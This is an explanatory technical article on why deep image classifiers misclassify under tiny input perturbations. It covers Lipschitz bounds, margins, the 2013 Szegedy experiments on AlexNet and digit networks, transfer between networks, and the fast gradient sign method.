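# Discontinuities in the input-output mapping of deep neural networks and misclassification under small perturbations

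## What a classifier computes and what "discontinuous" means

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "ostrich". Since about 2012 the best ones have been deep neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings a computer adjusts using many labelled examples. These networks label new photographs well, but someone who knows how to look can usually find a change to a photograph that is too faint for a person to notice and switches the label to a wrong one. The changed image is called an adversarial example. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described this effect in deep networks and concluded that they learn mappings that are "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent".

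The label of any classifier is discontinuous, even if the classifier is perfect, but the numbers a neural network computes before choosing a label are almost always continuous. Szegedy and colleagues had found outputs that were steep rather than discontinuous, changing a great deal when the input changed too little to see.

### Scores and labels

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green, blue) for a colour one. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. Most of the experiments use three public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels (784 numbers). CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 numbers each) in ten classes, such as frog and truck. ImageNet contains photographs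 of many sizes, which researchers usually sort into 1,000 classes and crop to about 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 numbers).

A network passes this list through a series of layers. In the standard form, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets and applies a simple function to each entry of the result (Petersen and Zech, 2025, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). The most common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer leaves out the ReLU and produces one score per class. The label is the class with the largest score.

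*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the continuous score function, which turns an image into a list of scores, from the classifier, which picks the index of the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, so the top two classes tie, and the label switches there.

A classifier's label must change abruptly somewhere between an image it labels 3 and one it labels 7. On a straight line between them in the space of possible images, the midpoint's label differs from that of at least one end, so at least one half of the line has ends with different labels. That half can be divided in the same way, and so on. After twenty halvings, the two ends are about a million times closer together than at the start and still have different labels. The same argument applies to any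 classifier that must label every image, including a person who has to answer "3" or "7" every time.

Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, call this formal instability, meaning that for any distance, however small, some pair of inputs that close together has different labels. They also say that it need not matter if an input picked at random is unlikely to lie near a boundary. That seems right, and it limits what the argument can explain. Adversarial examples are puzzling because the boundary runs very close to the ordinary photographs people want to classify, and the existence of a boundary somewhere does not explain why it is so close to them.

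The scores, by contrast, are continuous in the input, because matrix multiplication, addition and the ReLU are each continuous, and a chain of continuous steps is continuous. Petersen and Zech prove that ReLU networks can compute exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions, whose graphs are flat facets joined at their edges. However, some networks are intrinsically discontinuous. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) lists quantised networks, which round their internal numbers to a few levels, and spiking networks, which communicate in all-or-nothing pulses.

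### Discontinuous, steep, non-smooth

Suppose a toy classifier takes the brightness x of a single pixel as its only input and outputs sigmoid(1000(x − 0.5)). The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so the output can be read as the probability that the pixel is "bright". At grey level 127, x is 127/255 and the output is about 0.12. At grey level 128, the output is about 0.88. A change of one grey level, which nobody can see on a screen, moves the output from a fairly confident "dark" to a fairly confident "bright".

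The graph still has no gap. Between x = 0.4999 and x = 0.5001 the output rises from 0.475 to 0.525, and closer in the curve looks like a very steep straight line. The sigmoid's own slope never exceeds 1/4. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects some earlier papers that gave this limit as 1. The factor of 1000 raises the maximum slope to 250, compared with a slope of 1 for a plain ramp from 0 at black to 1 at white.

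Discontinuous, steep and non-smooth mean different things. A function is discontinuous if it jumps, as a classifier's label does, with a gap that stays the same size however far one zooms in. It is steep if it changes a lot over a short distance, where "short" is relative to a chosen scale, here the smallest change a person could see. It is non-smooth if it has a kink, a point where the slope jumps, as the ReLU does at zero. Steepness and kinks are largely unrelated. The toy classifier is very steep but smooth, and the ReLU has a kink although its slope never exceeds 1.

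Papers do not always distinguish discontinuity from steepness. Szegedy and colleagues write that a "smoothness assumption" fails for deep networks. By smoothness they mean that every input close enough to a training image gets a high probability of the correct class, so their claim is about steepness near the data.

### Measuring steepness

Measuring steepness requires a way to measure the size of a change in the input, and two norms are commonly used. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Raising every pixel value by one grey level has ℓ∞ size 1/255, about 0.004, for any image. The ℓ2 size of the same change is 0.11 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet crop. The ℓ2 size grows because the small changes add up over more pixels, so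 an ℓ2 figure means little unless the reader knows the dataset.

The gradient of a score is the list of rates at which that score changes with each input coordinate, and its length is the slope in the steepest direction. The Jacobian stacks the gradients of all the scores, one row per class. Both describe a single point. The Lipschitz constant L covers all points at once: it is the smallest number for which

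‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where F is the score function. If the inequality only has to hold for pairs inside some region, L is a local Lipschitz constant, otherwise a global one. For a single differentiable score, Luo and colleagues note, L equals the greatest gradient length anywhere. For the whole list of scores it is the largest factor by which the Jacobian, at any input, can stretch a vector.

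A chain of layers can stretch a change by at most the product of the layers' constants, so multiplying them gives an upper limit on L with little computation. This limit is often far above L, because there may be no single change to the image that every layer stretches by its maximum. Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for very simple networks, as *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes, so no efficient general method is known.

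Brau and colleagues state that every feed-forward network of standard layers has some finite L, except those with attention layers. Normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network to keep them in a workable range, can also cause problems. Batch normalisation is harmless in a finished network, where it amounts to multiplying by fixed numbers. During training, it divides by a quantity that depends on the current batch of images, and when that quantity is close to zero, a small change in the input can change the output a lot. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that with this kind of division L can grow exponentially with the number of layers, even if no weight matrix stretches its input. They chose the weights to produce this growth, so the theorem describes the worst case, but it shows that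 a finite L can be too large to be reassuring.

### From steepness to distance

The boundary distance of an image is the size of the smallest change that takes it to the decision boundary. The Lipschitz constant and the margin together give a lower bound on this distance.

Suppose an image has margin m, and someone adds a perturbation of ℓ2 length r. The list of scores then moves by some vector of length at most L·r. For another class to catch up with the winner, its score has to rise and the winner's has to fall until the two moves together cover m. A vector of fixed length does this most efficiently by splitting itself evenly between the two: one score rises by L·r/√2, the other falls by L·r/√2, and the gap closes by √2·L·r. If that is less than m, the label cannot have changed. Hence

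boundary distance ≥ m / (√2 · L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives the full proof. If an MNIST network has L = 10 and a margin of 4 on some digit, the decision boundary is at least 0.28 from that digit, so changing every pixel by two grey levels (an ℓ2 distance of 0.22) cannot change the label. Brau and colleagues state the rule for other norms. In ℓ∞, L must be the Lipschitz constant for that norm, and the √2 becomes 2 because each of the two scores can move by the full L·r.

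A local Lipschitz constant also works, as long as the resulting radius stays inside the region where the constant holds. It usually guarantees a larger radius because steeper parts of the function outside that region don't affect it. Every version guarantees only that the label stays the same, so if the network misclassifies an image, it gives images within the radius the same wrong label.

However, a large L does not prove that an error lies close to a given image, as Szegedy and colleagues noted in 2013. The toy classifier is an example. Its two outputs are the probabilities of "bright" and "dark", and for this pair L is about 354. At x = 0.1 the margin is almost exactly 1, so the inequality guarantees that the boundary is at least 0.002 away, or half a grey level. The boundary is actually at x = 0.5, a distance of 0.4, or 102 grey levels. The steep stretch that makes L large is far from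 this input. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) gives the extreme case, in which two data points are separated by a plane where the output jumps. No finite L exists near the plane, but both points are safe from small changes.

L also depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying every score by 1000 multiplies L by 1000 but leaves every label and the whole boundary unchanged. For this reason, von Berg and colleagues consider the Lipschitz constant on its own uninformative about a classifier and use the average boundary distance instead. Practitioners routinely rescale scores by dividing them by a "temperature", which makes the stated probabilities less extreme, and *LiST* (2026) points out that this is the same operation as changing L. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show that networks with L = 1 can fit arbitrarily complicated boundaries,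 so a small L gives no protection if the margins are also small, because only the ratio of margin to L matters.

Even the ratio can be misleading, because L includes changes in the scores that don't affect the label. Adding the same steep function to every score raises L but doesn't change any margin.

Steepness does prove that an error is near in one situation. Within a single facet, a region where a ReLU network is exactly linear, the distance to the boundary between two classes is the difference between their scores divided by the length of that difference's gradient. Petersen and Zech show that a slightly longer step straight down the gradient flips the label, provided the facet extends that far. For the new label to be an error, the image's true class must also stay the same along the way.

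### Training and searching

Finding out whether an error lies near a particular image therefore usually requires a search, which uses the same tool that trains the network.

A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged. The cross-entropy loss, or prediction error, measures how wrong the network is. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the correct class receives, so it is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that lowers the average loss.

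A search for adversarial examples holds the weights fixed and changes the image in the direction that raises the loss, within a stated perturbation size. Backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to the pixels for this search, just as it computes the gradient with respect to the weights for training. Training lowers the loss only at the images in the training set, so it does not directly check the inputs between them, which the search explores.

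Petersen and Zech define an adversarial example as an altered image that lies within a stated distance of the original, that a person would put in the same class as the original, and that the classifier gets wrong even though it gets the original right. Crossing the boundary is not sufficient because the change of label may be correct, as when someone alters a 3 until people read it as an 8.

A successful search gives an upper limit on the boundary distance and the inequality gives a lower limit, but the two can be far apart. Tsuzuku and colleagues computed both for a small network trained in the ordinary way on 28 × 28 images. The median guarantee was 0.012 in ℓ2, equivalent to changing nine pixels by one grey level. The median perturbation found by a search method called DeepFool was 0.97, or roughly nine grey levels on every pixel. They estimated that a factor of about 40 in this eighty-fold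 gap came from the upper limit on L exceeding the true global constant, and a factor of less than 2 from the difference between the local constant and the search result. The network's nearest errors were therefore probably at distances much closer to 0.97 than to 0.012.

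## The 2013 experiments on digit networks and AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues tested the smoothness assumption, usually left unstated, that a network will correctly classify images almost identical to a training photograph. This assumption underlay one explanation of why a deep network can recognise a car from an angle that none of its training photographs show. The explanation was that stacked layers let the network generalise to images whose pixels differ greatly from those of every training example.

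They tested this assumption on three kinds of network. The smallest were digit classifiers trained on MNIST. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by three fully connected layers. QuocNet has about a billion adjustable weights and was trained on some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. The team added a classifier on top of it to label images as "car" or "not car". They report finding an adversarial example very close to the original for every image they tried on each of these networks.

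### The search

Given an image x and a wrong label l, the ideal search would find the shortest change r, in ℓ2 length, for which the network labels x + r as l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. That problem is hard to solve directly. A label is all-or-nothing, so until it switches it gives no hint about which way to move. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the requirement on the label with the loss, which is continuous:

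minimise c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss measures error relative to the wrong label l, so lowering it raises the probability of l. The first term keeps the change small, and the constant c sets the weight of that term relative to the loss. For a fixed c, they minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it take better steps than plain gradient descent. They used a version with box constraints, which keep the pixel values in range. They then checked the network's label for the changed image, adjusted c and ran the minimisation again.

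The paper specifies the smallest c that works, which looks like a slip. Since c multiplies the length of the change, a smaller c allows a longer change, and the shortest change comes from the largest c that still produces the wrong label. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, avoid the problem by multiplying the loss by the constant instead. They double the constant until the network gives the wrong label, then repeatedly halve the interval between the last failure and the first success. In either form, L-BFGS can find a change that is shorter only than similar changes, so its length is an upper limit on the distance to the nearest image with label l.

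Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) independently developed a similar search in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper whose online copy is dated 2017. They worked in computer security, where spammers had long reworded messages to get past filters. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, researchers knew before 2010 that attackers could evade linear classifiers this way. Biggio and colleagues extended the attack to non-linear classifiers, including small neural networks, by following the gradient of the classifier's continuous score within a fixed distance of the original input.

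Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. Keywords are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove, so the experiments allowed only additions. With 5 to 10 added keywords, malicious files almost always got past a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with the plane that leaves the widest gap between them). An attacker who could not inspect the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files and designing the attack against the substitute. They also altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it 7, although the result looked little like a 7.

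The neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions in the networks' score, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the search continued and found many more files that evaded detection, which it had previously missed.

Biggio and colleagues studied how an attacker could evade a classifier, and changes made for that purpose, such as adding a keyword, do not have to be invisible. Szegedy and colleagues also showed that changes too faint to notice could fool some of the most accurate image classifiers of the time. Brau and colleagues, who include Biggio, credit both groups.

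### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues measured each perturbation by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared change in pixel value. On AlexNet, the average over 64 images was 0.006508, or about 1.7 grey levels out of 255. For a 224 × 224 colour crop, that corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 2.5.

The digit networks needed larger changes per pixel than AlexNet. The table gives the average change that brought each network's accuracy on its training images to zero. The "linear" classifiers have no hidden units. Weight decay is a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small.

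| Digit classifier | Error on ordinary test images | Average change (root mean square) | In grey levels | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 16 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 26 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 36 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 17 | 1.8 |
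| Autoencoder, 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 22 | 2.4 |

(The autoencoder's hidden layer first learned to reproduce its own input, and the team then trained a classifier on top of it.)

The deeper networks made far fewer errors on unperturbed images than the linear classifiers, but they were no harder to fool with small perturbations. Heavier weight decay made the linear classifiers harder to fool, but it also made them misclassify many more unperturbed images.

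The word "imperceptible" fits the AlexNet perturbations much better than the digit perturbations, because a change of 15 grey levels per pixel is often visible on a plain black background. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that people can easily see the changes that fool linear classifiers on MNIST, and doubt that these are the same phenomenon as the invisible changes that fool deep networks on photographs.

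Szegedy and colleagues had no results yet for convolutional networks on MNIST. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, soon ran a slightly simplified version of the search on a convolutional network that mislabelled only 0.9% of ordinary test digits. The network mislabelled every altered digit.

Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes a digit hardly readable, yet 51% of such digits still got the correct label. The adversarial changes that reduced accuracy to zero were about a sixteenth of that size. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the adversarial size, the two networks with hidden layers mislabelled at most 5% of digits.

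### Transfer between networks

Training starts from random weights, so these errors might have been particular to each network. To find out, Szegedy and colleagues tested the examples made for each digit network on all the others.

Examples made for the 200-unit network caused 20.3% errors on the 100-unit network, and examples made for the 100-unit network caused 6.6% errors on the 200-unit network. Neither network made any errors on the unaltered training images, or on images with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. The examples made for the most heavily penalised linear classifier were changed more than twice as much, and each network misclassified almost half of them. Some other error rates are less significant than they seem. For example, the same linear classifier mislabelled 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network, but it also mislabelled 21.2% of the unaltered training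 images.

These networks had all trained on the same images, so the team split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images. They trained networks A (two hidden layers of 100 units) and B (layers of 123 and 456 units) on the first half, and network C, built like A, on the second. They made adversarial examples from MNIST test images, then repeated the test after scaling up every perturbation to a root mean square of 0.1.

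| Images altered to fool | Size of change | Errors by A (first half) | Errors by B (first half) | Errors by C (second half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, lengthened | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, lengthened | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, lengthened | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
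| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Before the changes were lengthened, the evidence for transfer between the two halves was weak. The networks mislabelled about 2% of ordinary test images and 5% to 8% of adversarial examples made for networks trained on the other half. Nearly all the error rates for adversarial examples are whole multiples of 1/256, which suggests samples of 256 images, and with so few images a gap of three or four points could partly be chance. The lengthened changes are much stronger evidence, because they caused error rates of 22% to 50% across the halves, while random noise of the same size caused error rates below 3%. Networks with no training image in common had evidently learned boundaries that lie close to the data in similar directions.

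*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) adds that when several models misclassify the same example, they often choose the same wrong class. It attributes this to the models all resembling the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data. Later work, summarised in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), has linked transfer to the models' complexity and to how closely the perturbation aligns with their weights.

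Transfer lets an attacker fool a network without seeing inside it, but it is unreliable. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici that found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular example will fool a particular unseen model. Transfer also depends on the source network. In the tests in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), examples transferred best from networks trained on adversarial examples to make them robust.

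### The layer-by-layer bound

Szegedy and colleagues also examined how a tiny change to an input could grow so much through a network. They calculated the maximum factor by which each layer of AlexNet can magnify the difference between two inputs.

For a ReLU layer with weight matrix W and offsets b, and any two inputs x and x′,

‖ReLU(Wx + b) − ReLU(Wx′ + b)‖ ≤ ‖W(x − x′)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x − x′‖.

The first inequality holds because the ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. It leaves two positive numbers unchanged, sends two negative numbers to zero, and, if one is negative and one positive, moves the negative one up to zero, towards the other. Since this is true of every entry, the ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. The bias b cancels in the subtraction. In the second inequality, ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector.

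A convolutional layer written out as one matrix would be enormous, so Szegedy and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, except that a layer that skips positions merges some frequencies. A fairly small matrix can therefore describe what happens at each frequency or merged group. The layer's spectral norm is the largest norm among these matrices.

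AlexNet also has max-pooling layers, which slide a window over the previous layer's output and keep the largest value at each position. Suppose a is the largest value in a window for the first input and b is the value at the same place for the second. The second input's maximum is at least b, so the first maximum can exceed it by at most a − b. The same holds with the inputs swapped, so the two maxima differ by no more than the largest difference between corresponding values in the window. If the windows do not overlap, each difference counts at most once, so pooling cannot increase the total distance.

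Szegedy and colleagues treated all max-pooling this way, but AlexNet's windows overlap. They are 3 × 3 and move two places at a time, so a single value can be the maximum in four windows. A difference in that value then appears four times in the output, and the distance can grow by a factor of √4 = 2. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, prove the general rule that the distance can grow by up to the square root of the largest number of windows that share a value, and note that other authors sometimes overlook it.

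The first version of the 2013 paper gives upper bounds of 20, 10, 7, 7.3 and 11 for AlexNet's convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its fully connected layers. Their product is about 5.6 million. A February 2014 revision lowers the first bound to 2.75 and raises the fourth to 7.5, which reduces the product to about 790,000. Accounting for AlexNet's three overlapping pooling layers would multiply either product by eight. The bounds also leave out the original network's normalisation layers.

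A product of 790,000 means that the sizes of the weight matrices don't rule out AlexNet being extremely steep, but it doesn't show that the network is that steep anywhere. Suppose a photograph has a margin of 10 between its top two scores. The inequality between margin and boundary distance then guarantees the label only for changes shorter than about 0.000009, whereas the changes found by the search had an average length of about 2.5. By the same inequality, the label can switch at a distance of 2.5 only if the Lipschitz constant is at least 2.8. Adversarial examples like AlexNet's could therefore exist in a network hundreds of thousands of times less steep than the product allows. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a product of about 2,510 for the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet, but the steepest slope at any of 500 images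 was 1.44.

### Pockets and rational numbers

Szegedy and colleagues offered two conjectures about how a network can label nearly all new images correctly when a mislabelled image lies right beside each of them. One was that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets", which random sampling around an image would rarely hit but an optimiser can find. The other was that adversarial examples are distributed like the rational numbers. Every interval on the number line, however short, contains a rational number, yet a number picked at random from the line has zero probability of being rational. Adversarial examples might likewise be so rare that they never turn up in a test set, and still lie close to virtually every image in it. The researchers added that they had no deep understanding of how often such examples occur.

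Tanay and Griffin built a classifier from the comparison with the rational numbers. It labels each irrational number correctly by its sign and mislabels every rational number. It is therefore right with probability 1 on a randomly chosen real number, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to that number. Tanay and Griffin then ask why training would produce such a strange rule. The 2013 paper offers little explanation beyond the high non-linearity of deep networks.

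Taken literally, the comparison with the rational numbers fails for any network with a finite Lipschitz constant, and the layer bounds imply that AlexNet has one. In such a network, any correctly labelled image with a positive margin is surrounded by a region without errors, so the errors are not dense. Any mislabelled image with a positive margin is likewise surrounded by a region containing only errors, so the errors have positive volume, unlike the rational numbers.

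The pocket conjecture is harder to dismiss on the 2013 evidence alone. Resistance to random noise fits it, but Tanay and Griffin note that a boundary close to the data would produce the same resistance, because in so many dimensions a random change rarely points towards the boundary. Suppose the boundary near a digit is flat and 1.6 away. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel has a total length of about 8.4, but it typically moves the image only 0.3 along the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Within two years, Gu and Rigazio and then Tabacof and Valle reported that adversarial images lie in fairly large regions, not at isolated points.

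### Two proposed remedies

The first remedy was to train on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a pool of them into the ordinary training set and continually replaced some with new ones. They altered the outputs of hidden layers as well as the images, training the layers above on the result, and found that altering higher layers was more useful. A digit network with two hidden layers of 100 units each then had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% using weight decay alone and about 1.3% using dropout, which switches off random units during training. These error rates are for ordinary digits and do not measure whether a new search would have fooled the retrained network less easily.

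The second remedy, in the 2014 revision, was to penalise the upper bound on how much each layer can stretch differences during training. Gu and Rigazio tried something close to this, penalising the slope of each layer at the training images. The average change needed to fool the four networks they trained on digits rose by 8% to 27%, but the search for such changes still succeeded on every image. Errors on ordinary test digits rose from 1.8% to 2.3% on one network and from 0.9% to 1.2% on the convolutional one.

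Gu and Rigazio had also tried cleaning the images first, with a separate network that learned to turn adversarial digits back into the originals. It undid at least 90% of the errors. But the cleaner and the classifier together form one longer network, and when Gu and Rigazio ran the search on the combined network, they found adversarial examples even closer to the original digits than before.

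## A linear classifier of handwritten digits

The 2013 paper attributed adversarial examples to the high non-linearity of deep networks. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and Christian Szegedy, who had both co-written that paper, and Jonathon Shlens argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are easy to fool because they are too close to linear. Their simplest example is a classifier with no hidden layers that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it has no jumps, kinks or unusually steep places, yet a limited change to each pixel makes it misclassify almost every digit.

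### The worst change within a limit

The classifier is a logistic regression. It multiplies each of the 784 pixel values by a weight and adds up the products and an offset:

score(x) = w · x + b.

A sigmoid turns the score into the probability that the digit is, say, a 7, and the classifier labels it a 7 when the score is positive. It mislabels 1.6% of ordinary digits.

Suppose someone may change each pixel value by at most ε, so that the whole change η has an ℓ∞ size of at most ε. The score then moves by w · η, which is the sum of the products wⱼηⱼ over all pixels. No single product can exceed ε|wⱼ|, and it reaches that value when ηⱼ is ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so every product can reach its maximum at once. The change that raises the score most is therefore

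η = ε · sign(w), which raises it by ε · ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

With ε = 0.25, this change raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A quarter of the pixel range is 64 grey levels, which is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this choice of ε by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits.

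### Why random changes do so little

Suppose a linear score on a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 8/255, or eight grey levels. Changing every input by ε in the direction aligned with the sign of its weight raises the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, most of the products cancel. The change in the score then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017.

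Both changes alter every pixel by exactly eight grey levels, but the aligned change has 55 times the effect of the random one, 55 being roughly the square root of the number of inputs, 3,072. Aligned contributions all have the same sign, so their total grows in proportion to the number of inputs n. The variances of independent random contributions add up, so their typical total grows only as √n, and the ratio of the two totals is therefore √n. This ratio is 28 for a 784-pixel digit and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, though unequal weights make it somewhat smaller. The chance that random signs produce even a tenth of the aligned effect on the CIFAR-10 example is below one in four million.

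The function in this example is not steep by the usual measure. Its gradient has an ℓ2 length of 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.55, at every input, so its Lipschitz constant is lower than that of a ramp from black to white. The score changes by 0.96 because changing every pixel by eight grey levels adds up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. This allows another interpretation of the 2013 results, in which the effects of many small slopes add up and the function need not be jagged anywhere.

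Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared the effects of aligned and random changes on real networks. They trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and a gradient-based search found adversarial examples for about 90% of test images. They tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images. When the random changes were up to twice as long as the adversarial one, at least one of the 2,000 fooled the network on 0.17% of the images. The figure rose to 2.6% at up to five times the length and 41% at up to ten times. For ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, the figure was 2.5% at ten times the length.

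Sutton and colleagues also prove that near a flat stretch of boundary, the chance of a random change crossing it shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs. The 41% figure is too high for a perfectly flat boundary. With 3,072 inputs, a random change ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one would cross such a boundary only if it landed more than five standard deviations out, which would almost never happen in 2,000 attempts. Either the boundary bends towards many of the images, or the search often missed the shortest change.

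### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector, but close to a given image its loss is roughly linear, with the gradient playing the part of w. Applying the same argument to the loss J gives

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one pass of backpropagation and one step, where the 2013 search ran a whole optimisation for each image. For logistic regression the method finds the exact worst case, and for a deep network it is an approximation.

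| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate after the step | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Each unit of a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. The ε for CIFAR-10 applies to pixel values rescaled to have a standard deviation of about 0.5. On ImageNet, a step of 0.007, about one grey level, changed the label that the deep network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

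These error rates suggest that the loss changes fairly smoothly on the scale of ε. If it were jagged on that scale, the gradient at the original image would poorly predict the loss a full step away, and a single step would often fail to cause an error. Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one digit along the gradient-sign direction and plotted the maxout network's ten class scores. The scores were conspicuously piecewise linear, and the wrong labels filled long unbroken stretches of the line, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are scattered like the rational numbers among the reals.

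They point out that this near-linearity is deliberate. Designers choose units such as the ReLU because networks made of them are easy to train. By contrast, each unit in the table's RBF (radial basis function) network responds strongly only near one stored pattern. This network still misclassified over half the digits after the step, but its confidence in those mistakes averaged 1.2%, against 60.6% on ordinary digits. RBF units generalise poorly, however, and the deeper versions they tried were hard to train.

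Goodfellow and colleagues also tested their linear explanation of transfer, using examples made for the maxout network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both mislabelled an example, they gave it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%.

Adding random noise to images is a weak attack, and training on such images also gave little protection against adversarial examples. A maxout network trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still mislabelled 86.2% of fast-gradient-sign examples, compared with 89.4% when trained without the noise.

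### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin accept that linear classifiers can have adversarial examples but deny that linearity and many inputs are enough to produce them. Their first objection is that the argument covers only the change in the score, although the score itself also grows with the number of pixels. In the CIFAR-10 example, suppose the offset makes a uniform mid-grey image score zero, and a photograph's pixels differ from mid-grey by an average of a in the direction of the weights' signs. The photograph's score is then 30.72 × a, and the aligned change moves it by 30.72 × ε. The label therefore flips once ε exceeds a, regardless of the number of pixels.

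To check this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by 51, and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers mislabelled 2.7% of ordinary digits. The ℓ2 change needed to make the classifier mislabel 99% of digits rose from 4.6 at the smaller size to 31 at the larger, but if the change is spread evenly over the image, it is about 40 grey levels per pixel at both sizes.

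They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. Moving an image towards the boundary therefore turns its right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the classes. Moving it further produces a real member of the other class. A change aligned with the weights still has about 70 times the effect of a random one here, so a large gap between their effects does not by itself mean that small changes will cause misclassification.

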